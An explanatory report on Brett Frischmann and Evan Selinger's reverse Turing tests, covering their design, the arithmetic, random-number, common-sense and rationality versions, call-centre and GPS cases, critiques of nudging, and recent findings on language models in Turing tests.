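# Brett Frischmann's reverse Turing tests for judging whether humans behave like machines

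## What Frischmann proposed and how the test works

A reverse Turing test checks whether an observer can tell a person apart from a simple machine. In the original test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine passes if an observer mistakes it for a person, and some AI researchers have treated passing as an end goal. The American legal scholar Brett Frischmann reversed the test to study people. He reasoned that if someone's workplace or phone leads them to behave just as a machine would, those surroundings are worth examining more closely.

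Frischmann and Selinger (2018) observe in *Re-Engineering Humanity* that the public mostly hears the common complaint that technology dehumanises people as alarmism, and so it goes untested. Frischmann particularly wanted to detect slow changes. Stanford CIS, in *Can Technology Turn Humans Into Machines?*, quotes him telling the Observer that people notice immediate harms right away but often don't stop to assess subtle effects. His talk slides, *Being Human in the Twenty First Century*, end with frogs in warming water, which have to feel the temperature change before they can wonder whether it is too hot or who controls the heat.

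### From working paper to book

Frischmann, then teaching at Cardozo Law School in New York, set out the idea in *Human-Focused Turing Tests*, a working paper dated 22 September 2014. He claimed to offer the first systematic approach to identifying when technologies dehumanise. He proposed tests of four capabilities (arithmetic, random number generation, common sense and rationality) and used the last two to examine government "nudging".

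The test has gone by several names. A 2016 Nextgov article, *Instead of Asking, 'Are Robots Becoming More Human?'*, reported that Frischmann and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, were calling for an "inverse Turing Test". The legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher used "reverse" instead in *Reverse Turing Tests* (2016). By the time the book came out in 2018, Frischmann had moved to Villanova University, and he and Selinger had settled on "techno-social engineering test". They use "techno-social engineering" to mean the way technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act, so the new name emphasizes the shaping more than the person. The idea changed less than the name did, since passages that Danaher quotes from the 2014 paper appear almost word for word in the book.

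In Frischmann's usage, a person passes a reverse Turing test by coming across as a machine. Some commentators, including Danaher, call the same outcome failing. The rest of this report uses "pass" in Frischmann's sense.

### Turing's game from the human side

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something people could check, and he started from a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out from their written answers which is which, while the man tries to mislead. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine that is trying to seem human. Turing predicted that by 2000 an interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Frischmann and Selinger remark that computers "didn't quite make it", but computers have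 since succeeded. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time.

The "Turing line" is Frischmann and Selinger's name for the boundary between humans and machines that the game presupposes. They assume that the line exists, but leave open whether it is sharp or fuzzy, whether it moves over time, and whether it is an illusion. AI researchers have approached it from the machine side, but the technologies they build also affect the people on the other side. Frischmann and Selinger think that what happens to those people in the meantime may matter more than whether anyone ever crosses the line.

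Seen from the human side, Turing's question becomes "Can humans not-think?" This is hard to answer, partly because not-thinking could be either a loss or a skill. As an example of the skill, Frischmann and Selinger imagine a criminal defendant who switches off any sign of emotion or intention in front of a clinical psychologist. It doesn't help much to answer that people not-think whenever they act on impulse or emotion, since impulses and emotions seem distinctively human. Frischmann and Selinger admit that the question is only a starting point. They mainly want to know when and how surroundings make people indistinguishable from simple machines.

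Frischmann and Selinger observe that Turing's test depends heavily on its rules and on keeping the participants in separate rooms. A program that fools an interrogator by text would presumably give itself away if the interrogator could see it. They therefore describe the test as itself a kind of machine, which takes in people and computers, applies fixed rules and produces judgements. They call such a constructed setting a "machine-environment", and they extend the idea to everyday settings, such as a web page that asks for a click on "I agree". Such a setting might make people indistinguishable from machines while they are inside it, or it might change them so that they stay that way after they leave. Evidence for the first effect is not evidence for the second, which would have to be tested in a different setting.

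### Setting up the test

The physical arrangement stays close to Turing's. The observer sits in one room, the people and machines sit in others, and they communicate only by text, so that looks and voices can't settle the matter. What Frischmann and Selinger vary is who knows what about the game and who is trying to win it. They list seven versions:

- (a) An ordinary Turing test, in which the experimenter looks for cases where the observer took a human for a machine.
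- (b) The same, except that the humans have instructions to deceive the observer, who doesn't know this.
- (c) As (b), but the machines' programmers know that the humans will play strategically.
- (d) As (b), but the observer knows.
- (e) As (c), but the observer knows too.
- (f) Any of these with simple machines, or at least with machines that don't deceive or play strategically.
- (g) Any of these with a computer as the observer.

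Version (b) breaks down because anyone can imitate a car by saying nothing. An observer who meets silence will attribute it to a machine and learn nothing about the person. Warning the observer might fix this, as might warning the programmers, whose machines could then stay silent too. But even a fair contest would measure how well people can act like machines on purpose, while Frischmann and Selinger mainly care about people who do it unintentionally. So they drop strategic play and settle on version (a) combined with (f) or (g), in which the human participants behave as themselves.

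The machine's strategy undermines the test just as much as the human's. Jones and Bergen's results illustrate this, though they ran their experiment for another purpose. Their interrogators had to choose between one human and one machine, so every time they picked GPT-4.5 as the human, they labeled a real person the machine. By the bare rules of version (a), nearly three quarters of the people compared with GPT-4.5 passed a reverse Turing test. Nobody would conclude that these people had stopped thinking, since they passed because GPT-4.5 imitated a human so well.

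The simple machine is there to remove this problem. In Turing's test the humans supply the baseline by acting normally. Frischmann and Selinger want something equally plain on the other side, and choose a machine that follows its program and makes no attempt to confuse or outwit anyone. If the observer still can't tell the two apart, the machine's cunning isn't the reason. (Chatbots that talk like people make this baseline look less natural than it did in 2018.)

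Frischmann and Selinger say little about why the observer might be a computer. One advantage is that a program can put the same questions to everyone and score the answers by rule, whereas human judges bring their own notions of what people are like. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a rudimentary computer observer, in which language models read 557 pairs of conversations from human Turing tests and decide which speaker was the human. Those models only read finished transcripts, while Frischmann and Selinger want questions that probe one capability at a time. A language model may well have absorbed human prejudices about how machines talk, so using a computer doesn't guarantee a neutral observer.

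In the rationality test, the experimenter tells the human participants that this is a conventional Turing test and that they should answer naturally. The experimenter may add, falsely, that the aim is to see whether the machines are clever enough to fool the observer. In fact the machines aren't trying to fool anyone, and the experimenter is looking for humans who seem like machines. Frischmann and Selinger don't explain why the participants are misled. Presumably people who knew the real aim would try to prove that they were human, and the experiment would then measure that effort instead of their ordinary behaviour.

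### Two steps, and an objection

All of this belongs to step one, observation, which can be an actual experiment or a thought experiment. Chapter 11 of the book, where Frischmann and Selinger develop the four tests, contains only thought experiments. They compare a pass to a yellow light, a reason to pause and look harder at what the environment is doing. Step two is to evaluate whether the techno-social engineering in this setting is bad for the people in it. The light turns green if it isn't and red if it is, and red means stopping to find out how deep the problem is and what the alternatives are.

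The two steps need to be kept separate because a person can match a machine without losing anything, for instance by being extraordinarily good at arithmetic. The authors don't always separate them. When they introduce the simple-machine baseline, they write that a finding of indistinguishability supports the inference that "something meaningful has been lost because of the engineered environment". Under their own scheme, that judgment belongs to step two, and it is wrong about the person who is good at arithmetic. Treating the finding as a yellow light is more defensible.

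An older objection to Turing's test could undermine step one. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the computer scientists Hayes and Ford (1995) point out that psychology students learn early on never to design an experiment to detect nothing. Turing's test does this, because a machine succeeds when the judge finds no difference. But a judge who finds no difference may have asked the wrong questions. Choosing the right ones depends on what intelligence is, which the test was supposed to let people avoid arguing about. Hayes and Ford add that such a test can register only complete success, so it can't measure progress.

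Frischmann and Selinger accept the description but consider it the test's virtue. Someone who gets a surprising result does have to go back and ask what it means, whether about the agent or about the observer's questions, and they built step two around this. They also note that Hayes and Ford end on a similar thought. Hayes and Ford suspect that Turing wanted to force people to think hard about what it means to be human, and if so, they see no need to reject his goal.

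The reply works against the charge that a pass has no fixed meaning, since Frischmann and Selinger mostly treat a pass as a prompt for further thought. It does less to answer the worry about the judge. If a dull observer can't tell an office worker from a machine, step two starts from a false alarm, and we can't learn how hard the observer looked by reflecting on what it means to be human. The point about partial progress is also a problem, because Frischmann is interested in small movements. He describes the two real cases at the end of his 2014 paper as incremental steps towards indistinguishability that fall well short of it. One fix would be to count mistakes. If observers take people for machines far more often in one setting than in another, with the same questions and the same sort of people, then there is a detectable difference of degree between the settings.

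### Two people taken for machines

People had mistaken humans for machines long before Frischmann took an interest. On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first Loebner Prize competition, a restricted Turing test in which each participant talked about a single topic. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist and one of the referees, reported in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that ten judges talked with six programs and two humans, in conversations of about seven minutes each. Three judges classified one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, as a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one of the three thought no human would know that much about him.

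It would be unreasonable to infer that Clay wasn't thinking. She knew a lot, and the judge underestimated how much people know. Five of the ten judges made the opposite mistake, rating as human a program whose "whimsical conversation" was mostly non sequiturs. The scoring added to the errors. Judges ranked the participants from least to most human and drew a line between computers and people, knowing that at least two of them were people. Exactly two were, so a judge who followed the instructions and put Clay among the computers had to classify at least one program as human.

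Judges have mistaken other hidden humans for machines, as they did Clay. Researchers call this the "confederate effect," and *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015) presents transcripts of more examples. Frischmann and Selinger take Clay's case as a warning about test design. Version (a) on its own will identify humans whom observers took for machines, but the reason may have nothing to do with not-thinking.

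Their other case is a call to American Express that a New York Times writer described in May 2014 under the headline "The Computerized Voice That Wasn't". The writer was convinced that the voice belonged to a computer doing a decent impression of a person, and asked about it outright in a follow-up call. The writer accepted that the agent was human only after learning that the agent was in India, and American Express later confirmed that the agent was human. The writer attributed the confusion to English being the agent's second language, but Frischmann and Selinger suspect that a constraining and heavily scripted workplace pushed the agent towards the Turing line. Frischmann's slides include a diagram of the call centre, with the employees on one side of the line and the machines on the other.

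They say themselves that this is a suspicion, and the evidence on American Express is mixed. Colvin (2012), in *AmEx customer service in action*, reported that the company's Jim Bush made sure callers got "unscripted conversation", which counts against the suspicion, although an outside contractor might have worked under different rules. But a writer for the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, described an American Express agent who couldn't issue a card because the caller had failed a computer-generated identity quiz, even after the caller explained that the quiz relied on wrong information. The agent may have chosen her own words, but she had no discretion over the decision. Scripts were spreading elsewhere. Fortune (2016) quoted a scripted expression of sympathy so long and careful that a customer might have doubted that a person was speaking.

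The complaint has since become common. In *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, Landymore relays Bloomberg's interviews with call-centre staff. One of them, Jessica Lindsey, takes American Express calls for the contractor Concentrix and regularly hears customers demand a real human. A colleague partly blames the employer, which requires staff to follow the script exactly or risk losing their jobs. A union researcher told Bloomberg that monitoring software can now flag an agent for using the wrong words or even the wrong tone of voice.

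All this fits the idea that the environment is responsible, but callers' expectations could also explain it, as they did for Clay. Many of these callers have just been talking to an automated system, so they expect a machine before the agent speaks. Frischmann and Selinger concede that earlier experience of automated call centres may have influenced the Times writer as well. A proper reverse Turing test could distinguish between the two explanations. The same agents would answer the same questions with and without the script, observers wouldn't know which was which, and the experimenter would compare the error rates. Using text-only answers would remove the effect of accent, though not of unusual phrasing.

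When callers accuse her of being a machine, Lindsey coughs or giggles, or asks what she could say to prove that she is real. A fraud-prevention worker whom Bloomberg calls Sarah, in a passage reproduced by Slashdot, has noticed that the AI never interrupts callers, so she interrupts them when they start shouting. People who work out tricks like these can still think. On this evidence, call-centre work makes people hard to tell from machines while they are on the phone, but there is no sign that the effect lasts after work.

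## Tests of arithmetic, random numbers and common sense

Frischmann and Selinger give the observer in a reverse Turing test questions about one capability at a time, because callers who mistake a call-centre worker for a machine don't learn which of the worker's abilities, if any, the workplace has affected. They first try the method on arithmetic and random numbers, which Frischmann calls "two preliminary tests" in his slides, and then apply it to common sense.

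### Two trial runs

In the arithmetic test, the observer is a program. It starts with sums of one- and two-digit numbers, works up to the square roots of three-digit numbers, and uses the answers to judge who is human. It can identify people because they get tired and make slips in easy sums, and get hard ones wrong, while a simple machine does neither. Danaher adds that the experimenter might have to slow the machine down to make the contest fair.

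The observer would recognise most people as human, but someone might get everything right if the test lasted only five or ten minutes, too short for fatigue to matter. Frischmann and Selinger call such an ability extraordinary, even "inhuman", but they consider it a useful skill that makes the person no less human. They also draw no conclusion about the humanity of everyone else, though some of those people might benefit from better teaching. They wonder whether such a skill might come with weaknesses in other areas, which the test wouldn't reveal.

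The arithmetic test also has a limitation that they don't mention. If calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, those people will make more mistakes, and the observer will find it easier to tell them from machines. A reverse Turing test registers a loss only when the loss makes people resemble the machine, so it misses the loss of a skill that machines have.

In the random number test, the observer asks for one number every five seconds for ten minutes, 120 in all, and sees how well it can predict them. An ordinary computer generates its numbers by feeding a starting value, called a seed, into an algorithm, so anyone who knows both can work out every number in advance. Frischmann and Selinger suggest assuming that the observer knows them or can work them out, though the test might not need this assumption. People don't use seeds. They avoid a 9 because they have just said 9,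 or they have favourite numbers or fall into patterns. Some people would therefore be unpredictable, and others would be predictable for different reasons than the machine.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the book, suggests what the observer would see. If the participants choose digits from 0 to 9, 120 numbers make 119 neighbouring pairs, and about 12 of those pairs would be immediate repeats in a random sequence. People tend to avoid repeating. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) cites an earlier study of 37 people in which repeats made up only 7.6 per cent of pairs, or about 9 in 119. That difference is too small to identify anyone, since roughly a quarter of random sequences this long have 9 repeats or fewer. The same people's habit of counting up or down was much more noticeable. Steps such as 4 to 5 or 8 to 7 made up about 32 per cent of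 their pairs, against 18 per cent in a random sequence, so the observer would see about 38 of them rather than 21.

Better statistics make the task easy. In *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, Angelike and Musch (2025) analysed sequences from 830 people, who each clicked 200 numbers from 1 to 9, one every 1.5 seconds. Using a measure that compares the first and last numbers in blocks of four, they could tell the human sequences from shuffled versions of the same numbers about 99 per cent of the time. Predicting a person's next number was much harder, and their best model was right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

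Someone who passed this test would produce numbers as a machine does, presumably by running an algorithm in their head. Frischmann and Selinger aren't sure whether that is an advantage, but they don't think it bears on the person's humanity. Danaher suggests that it might just mean the person knows a lot about randomness.

Frischmann and Selinger decide which abilities bear on being human before any test begins. Frischmann wrote in the abstract of his 2014 paper that arithmetic and random numbers don't involve "fundamental notions of what it means to be a human", while common sense and rationality do. This distinction may be right, but no test result could establish it.

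### What common sense depends on

Frischmann and Selinger take their definition of common sense from the philosopher Gerald Erion. In *The cartesian test for automatism* (2001), Erion revisited a method René Descartes proposed for telling people from automata, three centuries before Turing. Descartes considered both whether something can use language and how it acts. Erion interprets the part about action as a test of common sense, and thinks this makes Descartes' test harder for a machine to pass than Turing's.

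For Erion, the common-sense world contains the things people meet in ordinary experience, such as other people, plants, animals and simple features of the landscape, but not neurons or galaxies. Common sense, which almost every adult has, is the knowledge of this world "that allows each of us to survive and thrive", together with the abilities people need to act in it, including language.

A person could therefore pass the common-sense test only by seeming to lack what, in Erion's words, "even the most simpleminded adult human" can do. This is hard to imagine, but Frischmann and Selinger warn against assuming that common sense will always be there. They cite United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger, David Dao, in April 2017 to make room for airline employees. After a video of the removal caused an outcry, the chief executive, Oscar Munoz, blamed a "systems failure" for keeping employees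 from using common sense. Frischmann and Selinger suspect Munoz of dodging responsibility, but they note that people often think circumstances can suspend common sense.

They claim that common sense depends on a shared core of knowledge, a language, and enough social interaction to produce common understandings. Frischmann's slides label this "my claim", and the book offers little argument for it. The claim seems right for things people learn from one another, like what to do in a strange town. It is less obviously right for things a child could find out alone, such as the fact that a tipped cup spills.

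If the claim is right, restricting any of the inputs could erode common sense. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a man called Bob, whose community strongly disapproves of talk about ordinary events, so nobody pools what they learn from daily life. They suggest that information overload could have the same effect even without that disapproval. People who receive enough trivial status updates may skim them all and stop only for something extraordinary.

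### Alice gets lost

Their main thought experiment is about Alice, who gives a taxi driver an address and falls asleep. After the driver wakes her, takes her money and leaves, she realises she is in the wrong place. If she used common sense, she would look around, read the street signs, decide whether she is safe, and perhaps ask someone for help. She might not know how to do this if a device had always guided her, or if she had never talked with anyone about being lost. But Alice very probably has a smartphone, which can find her location and order another taxi, so if she lacks this knowledge, she may never find out.

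One of the authors asked people on Facebook and Twitter what Alice should do. Many said she should order an Uber. After several comments, someone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking for help.

Frischmann and Selinger accept that using the phone may well be the common-sense answer, but they are more interested in what Alice relies on. With a paper map she still has to work out where she is, and with a basic mobile phone she probably has to talk to someone. With a smartphone she does neither. They think this shift deserves attention, whether it means that the common sense is now in the device or that she has come to depend on the people who built it instead of people she knows.

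Danaher illustrates the same test with people who trust Google Maps so much that they ignore obvious signs that they are going the wrong way. Their problem differs from Alice's because they may know how to read the signs. In *Reversing Turing*, Frischmann describes a similar lapse. He changed the birthday on his Facebook profile to a random date, and when the day came his friends congratulated him, including two close relatives who knew his real birthday. A program that answered every birthday notification would have done the same. The relatives still knew the right date and would presumably have given it if asked, but they didn't use that knowledge when they congratulated him.

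### Could technology displace common sense?

Frischmann and Selinger turn the story of Alice into a general argument:

1. People face common problems in everyday life.
2. They develop common-sense solutions, which depend on the three inputs and, at least sometimes, on experimentation.
3. They also develop technology to solve problems. This takes knowledge and experimentation, but it doesn't necessarily take the three shared inputs.
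4. Some technology solves everyday problems.
5. If technology solves an everyday problem, people won't develop common-sense solutions to it. (In a weaker version, they are less likely to.)
6. If technology solves all everyday problems, people will lack common sense, or at least the part of it that concerns problem-solving.
7. People without common sense are indistinguishable from machines in at least one important respect.

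They regard the first four steps as uncontroversial, and the last as a restatement of what the test assumes. They doubt the strong version of step five, since people may keep using a common-sense solution alongside a device if it is worth the trouble. They also admit that the move from step five to step six lacks an explanation of how many small substitutions add up to a general loss.

The gap between steps five and six is large, because step five deals with one problem at a time, while step six supposes that technology has solved every problem. If technology has solved only some problems, people who no longer need to know how to find their way might develop common sense about something else. One of the book's reviewers gave her own driving as an example. Her mother never drove on highways, but the reviewer uses GPS to make long highway trips and run errands in Newark, which may "challenge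 and develop my common sense in a different way". She thought the same might be true of keeping in touch with friends and relatives, where technology brings many more interactions with fewer social cues.

Frischmann and Selinger describe such cases as moving parallel to the Turing line. The reviewer's point seems to me the best reply to the argument as it stands, because it makes the outcome depend on whether new problems appear as quickly as technology solves the old ones, which the seven steps don't address. But the new common sense she gains from driving to new places may not help if the GPS stops working in Newark. Clement Lee, a student of Frischmann and Selinger, suggested that the greatest shift towards machines comes when people lose common sense as a backup.

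Workers can also stop needing common sense when technology hasn't solved the problems they used it for. A receptionist needs common sense to deal with a completely unexpected request. Frischmann and Selinger point out that a call centre might decide it can do without sensible replies to such requests. The caller still has the problem, but the agent no longer has a reason to practise solving it. This describes scripted call-centre work better than the argument about technological solutions does.

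### What happens without the GPS

An experimenter can take a device away to find out whether people can still manage without it. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lifetimes and gave them virtual navigation tasks. Drivers with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more since the first test.

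The comparison between drivers can't settle whether GPS weakens spatial memory, because people who get lost easily may also use GPS more. The follow-up is more informative because it tracks changes in the same people, but it included only thirteen of them. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *How is GPS used?* that there is little research on how using GPS relates to navigating without it, and even less on how people use it. Someone who checks a route before leaving home relies on GPS much less than someone who follows spoken directions at every turn.

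Dahmani and Bohbot didn't try to tell their drivers apart from machines, as Frischmann's test would. Remembering routes is also only a small part of what Alice needs, since she could have a terrible memory for places and still think of asking a passer-by. The results give some support to the weaker version of step five for one skill, but they don't supply the missing link to step six.

A pass by someone who had handed navigation over completely would also be hard to interpret. Frischmann and Selinger point out that such a person might be using the free time to think about something more worthwhile. They concede that any suitable test would probably require the experimenter to have some idea of what the person was thinking. This is awkward, since the appeal of Turing's approach was that an observer could judge from answers alone.

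### When machines are no longer simple

The common-sense test works only if the machine lacks common sense. In a diagram for the book, Danaher lists lack of access to "collective folk wisdom" as a mark of machines, which was reasonable in 2018. Today a chatbot given Alice's situation can offer sensible advice about street signs and passers-by. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of writing about everyday life, so they can supply much of the knowledge in Erion's definition. Written answers don't show whether the models have the practical abilities he also included.

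Language models can also be hard to tell from humans in conversation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish. They expected judges to detect ChatGPT 5.2 because models have less Finnish to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. In 36 games, the judges identified the human correctly in 17, chose wrongly in 16 and were undecided in three. In 14 rounds, the judges looked for signs of a body and of access to the physical world, which is close to Erion's common-sense world, and did no better than chance.

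The judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right only twice. Each time they mistook the model for a human, they also took a real Finn for a machine. The mistake came from the judges' expectations, as it did for the judge who thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. An observer with an outdated idea of machines will misjudge which people behave like them.

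Some results are less favourable to the models. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant misidentified the language model. But they tested GPT-4, a much older model. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, so extra time doesn't necessarily expose a newer one. GPT-4.5 also did worse when it wasn't given a persona to adopt. Interrogators then chose it as the human only 36 per cent of the time, about half as often as when it had one, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article on the published version of Jones and Bergen's study. Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a human would.

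Even the random-number test has become less straightforward. Harrison collected 10,000 sequences from ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and found that only 0.1 per cent of pairs were repeats. At that rate, it would produce about one repeat in every eight of Frischmann and Selinger's ten-minute sessions. An observer who expected humans to avoid repeats would have picked ChatGPT as the human and the people as machines. Checking for runs that count up or down would have corrected the mistake, since ChatGPT produced them less often than chance. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* reports another human habit, favouring 7, in models that developers had trained further after they first learned from text.

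Newer models have kept some of these habits. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that models from the Gemini and Qwen families favour numbers such as 7 and 42. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see its earlier choices, it tended to jump away from the last one. Yet the strongest models could work through a simple random-number algorithm correctly if the researchers supplied the code and a seed. The same model can therefore look like a person or like an old-fashioned computer, depending on the task.

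Frischmann and Selinger avoid much of this trouble by using a simple machine as the baseline. A satnav with fixed rules doesn't change when a company releases a better chatbot, so an experimenter can compare results from different years. Their rules also allow other machines that don't deceive the observer, but that condition is no longer enough. The machine must also be simple, because a language model could admit what it is and still give Alice good advice.

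A drawback of the fixed baseline is that the test compares people with only one kind of machine. "Machine-like" then means something like rigid or insensitive to context, and an experimenter could test for those qualities without a machine for comparison.

More seriously, the simple baseline will miss people who depend on modern AI. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot about every decision and gives the observer its answers. Her replies will be sensible and nothing like a satnav's, so the observer will take her for a human with common sense, even if she couldn't cope without the chatbot. Comparing her answers with the chatbot's wouldn't help much, because people with common sense may give the same ones. The experimenter would learn more by taking the chatbot away and asking her again.

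## The rationality test and what it says about nudging

A person passes the rationality test by making better decisions than most people do, at least by economists' standards, whereas passing the common-sense test means lacking something that almost every adult has. Frischmann and Selinger think even passing the rationality test can be a warning, and they use the test to question programmes that help people decide well.

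### Rationality as a baseline

Frischmann and Selinger take their definition of instrumental rationality from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. In its simplest form, it means acting in whatever way best achieves your goals with the means you have. Economists usually make this precise with expected utility. They give each outcome a number, called its utility, that represents how much the person wants it. For each option, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A rational person chooses the option with the highest total.

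This definition is a good baseline because a simple machine can follow it exactly, while people depart from it in ways psychologists have documented. Frischmann and Selinger don't present it as an ideal. People sometimes act for symbolic reasons or out of ethical conviction, and they have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. All of these can lead to choices that are irrational under the definition. Danaher adds that biases in human reasoning are often essential to conduct we consider morally acceptable.

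### The Allais problem

The observer is a program that asks a series of choice problems. Frischmann and Selinger mention those of the French economist Maurice Allais but don't work through one. His best-known problem, in its usual dollar version, consists of two questions:

| Question | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
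| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second | D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A and then D. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but no set of utilities allows both. If u(5), u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing, choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

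0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the opposite of what the first choice implied.

A simple machine's answers depend on the utilities its programmer gave it. If it maximizes the average payout, it chooses B and D, because B is worth $1.39 million against $1 million for A, and D is worth $500,000 against $110,000 for C. Suppose instead that the programmer sets the utility of $0 at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 1.05, so that the extra $4 million hardly matters. The machine then chooses A and C, because A has an expected utility of 1 against 0.995 for B, and C has 0.11 against 0.105 for D. Whatever its utilities, it won't strictly prefer both A and D.

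Some people are consistent too, so the observer needs more than one problem. If 60 per cent of people answered each problem inconsistently, one problem would leave 40 per cent looking like machines. Five problems would leave about 1 per cent, assuming that people who did well on one were no more likely to do well on the others. They probably would be more likely to, since someone who has studied decision theory might get all five right.

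Frischmann and Selinger imagine that the observer uses machine learning to keep only the problems that work well. They then suppose that the observer eventually becomes a "perfect rationality detector", which can always tell humans from machines by the human tendency to act irrationally. No such program exists, and they use it only as a thought experiment.

The detector would also pick up choices that aren't mistakes. Someone might choose A because walking away with nothing would feel much worse after turning down a certain million. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, "nothing" in option B is worse than "nothing" in option D, and the contradiction disappears. Stanovich similarly says that humans notice subtle features of a situation that complicate their choices. Simple machines don't notice these features, so a person who passed the test might have stopped making errors or might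 have stopped caring about context.

Someone might pass even a test with a perfect detector because, as Frischmann and Selinger point out, how irrationally people behave depends on their environment. They quote Stanovich's observation that rational choice theory fits best where there is little room for error, as it does for firms in competitive markets, subsistence farmers and animals surrounded by predators. They conclude that a sufficiently constraining environment could make people behave just as the theory predicts.

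### Nudging people towards rational choices

A government might try to build such an environment by nudging. Frischmann quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea with the economist Richard Thaler and defines nudges as "low-cost, choice-preserving, behaviorally informed approaches to regulatory problems", such as default rules, simplification and disclosure requirements. Danaher's example is an American employer that pays part of its employees' wages into a pension unless they opt out, and raises the share over time.

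For their thought experiment, Frischmann and Selinger use a definition of nudging by Riccardo Rebonato, a finance professor. He defines it as the government exploiting people's biases to steer them, in an easily reversible way, towards the choices they would make with unlimited time and information and perfect powers of analysis. This is narrower than Sunstein's definition, which includes labels that tell people how much sugar is in a drink, though such labels needn't exploit a bias. Rebonato's definition suits the rationality test because the choice the government steers people towards is the one the simple machine would make.

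Supporters of nudging argue that it can make people healthier or better off at very little cost, without taking any options away. Critics reply that it undermines autonomy. Sunstein answers that some choice architecture, meaning the way options are arranged and presented, is unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food first. He adds that reminders and disclosures help people choose for themselves, that defaults save time for decisions people care about more, and that forcing someone to make an active choice can override their wish not to make one. These answers are persuasive when someone can see a nudge and easily refuse it. Frischmann and Selinger, however, are concerned with what happens to people who are nudged all the time.

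### The nudged workplace

Frischmann and Selinger begin by imagining a government that regulates an office or factory so that its workers routinely pass the rationality test. The government would count this as a success. Employers would presumably get higher productivity and safety, nobody would have to work there, and it is hard to imagine workers demanding a right to be irrational. Frischmann and Selinger still ask whether the workplace has increased or reduced the workers' abilities. They quote the economist E. F. Schumacher, who distinguished mechanisation that enhances a worker's skill from mechanisation that leaves the worker serving the machine.

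It isn't clear that nudges could produce this workplace. Stanovich's farmers and firms behave rationally because mistakes have serious consequences for them, whereas a nudge by definition leaves people free to choose any option without a serious penalty. A nudge that exploits a bias also leaves the bias in place. The employee with the automatic pension saves a sensible amount because she never gets round to opting out. She seems perfectly rational if the detector covers only her pension, but if it includes the Allais questions, she will probably answer them as she would have without the nudge.

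Frischmann and Selinger next suppose that the workers keep passing the test after they leave the workplace. These workers have become indistinguishable from machines, not only at work, and Frischmann and Selinger call an environment with such lasting effects "constructive". They admit that lasting effects might be welcome, since people could benefit from making better decisions throughout their lives. But they don't explain how nudges would have this effect. A nudge that gives workers information might teach them something they remember, but a default doesn't teach them anything.

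Finally, they imagine governments and firms nudging people in as much of life as possible. Whether the effects last would then matter less, because someone who never leaves the nudging environment has nowhere to behave differently. They therefore ask whether people will keep any practical freedom to be outside such environments.

They think it matters who does the nudging in a particular case, but not in the aggregate. For the rationality test, though, it matters a great deal. A government that follows Rebonato's definition pushes people towards the rational choice, while a shop that profits from impulse buying pushes them away from it. The shop's nudging would make its customers easier to tell from machines, so the test would flag the well-meaning government but not the shop.

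The last scenario also explains why Frischmann judges nudging as a whole. In *Nudging Humans* (2021), he criticizes the theory and agenda "rather than one nudge or another", because he thinks people who design nudges neglect their long-term effects on beliefs, preferences and abilities. A single default may be easy to justify on its costs and benefits, but assessing each default separately misses the effect of living among thousands of them. This is a good reason to study nudges together, but it doesn't show that their total effect is harmful. A critic who never examines single nudges will also find it hard to say which ones to remove.

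### Does better reasoning make people machine-like?

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson objected to the whole comparison in a 2016 response to Danaher's article, writing, "But computing better doesn't make us more machinelike." She regards computation as part of nature, like physics or biology, and thinks people become more rational because they communicate and learn from one another. They will never be perfectly rational, because working out the best answer takes time. Someone who takes longer to recognise a car than to cross the street can never work out a good moment to cross. People therefore use rules of thumb, and so does AI. Bryson describes common sense as a collection of these rules that cultures have built up, and she expects machines to contain more and more of it.

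Frischmann and Selinger can reply that they only chose a baseline and never claimed that rationality belongs to machines. But then passing the rationality test means little more than that someone's choices fit expected utility theory. They already accept that being as good at arithmetic as a machine doesn't make a person less human, and Bryson asks why learning to make better decisions should be any different.

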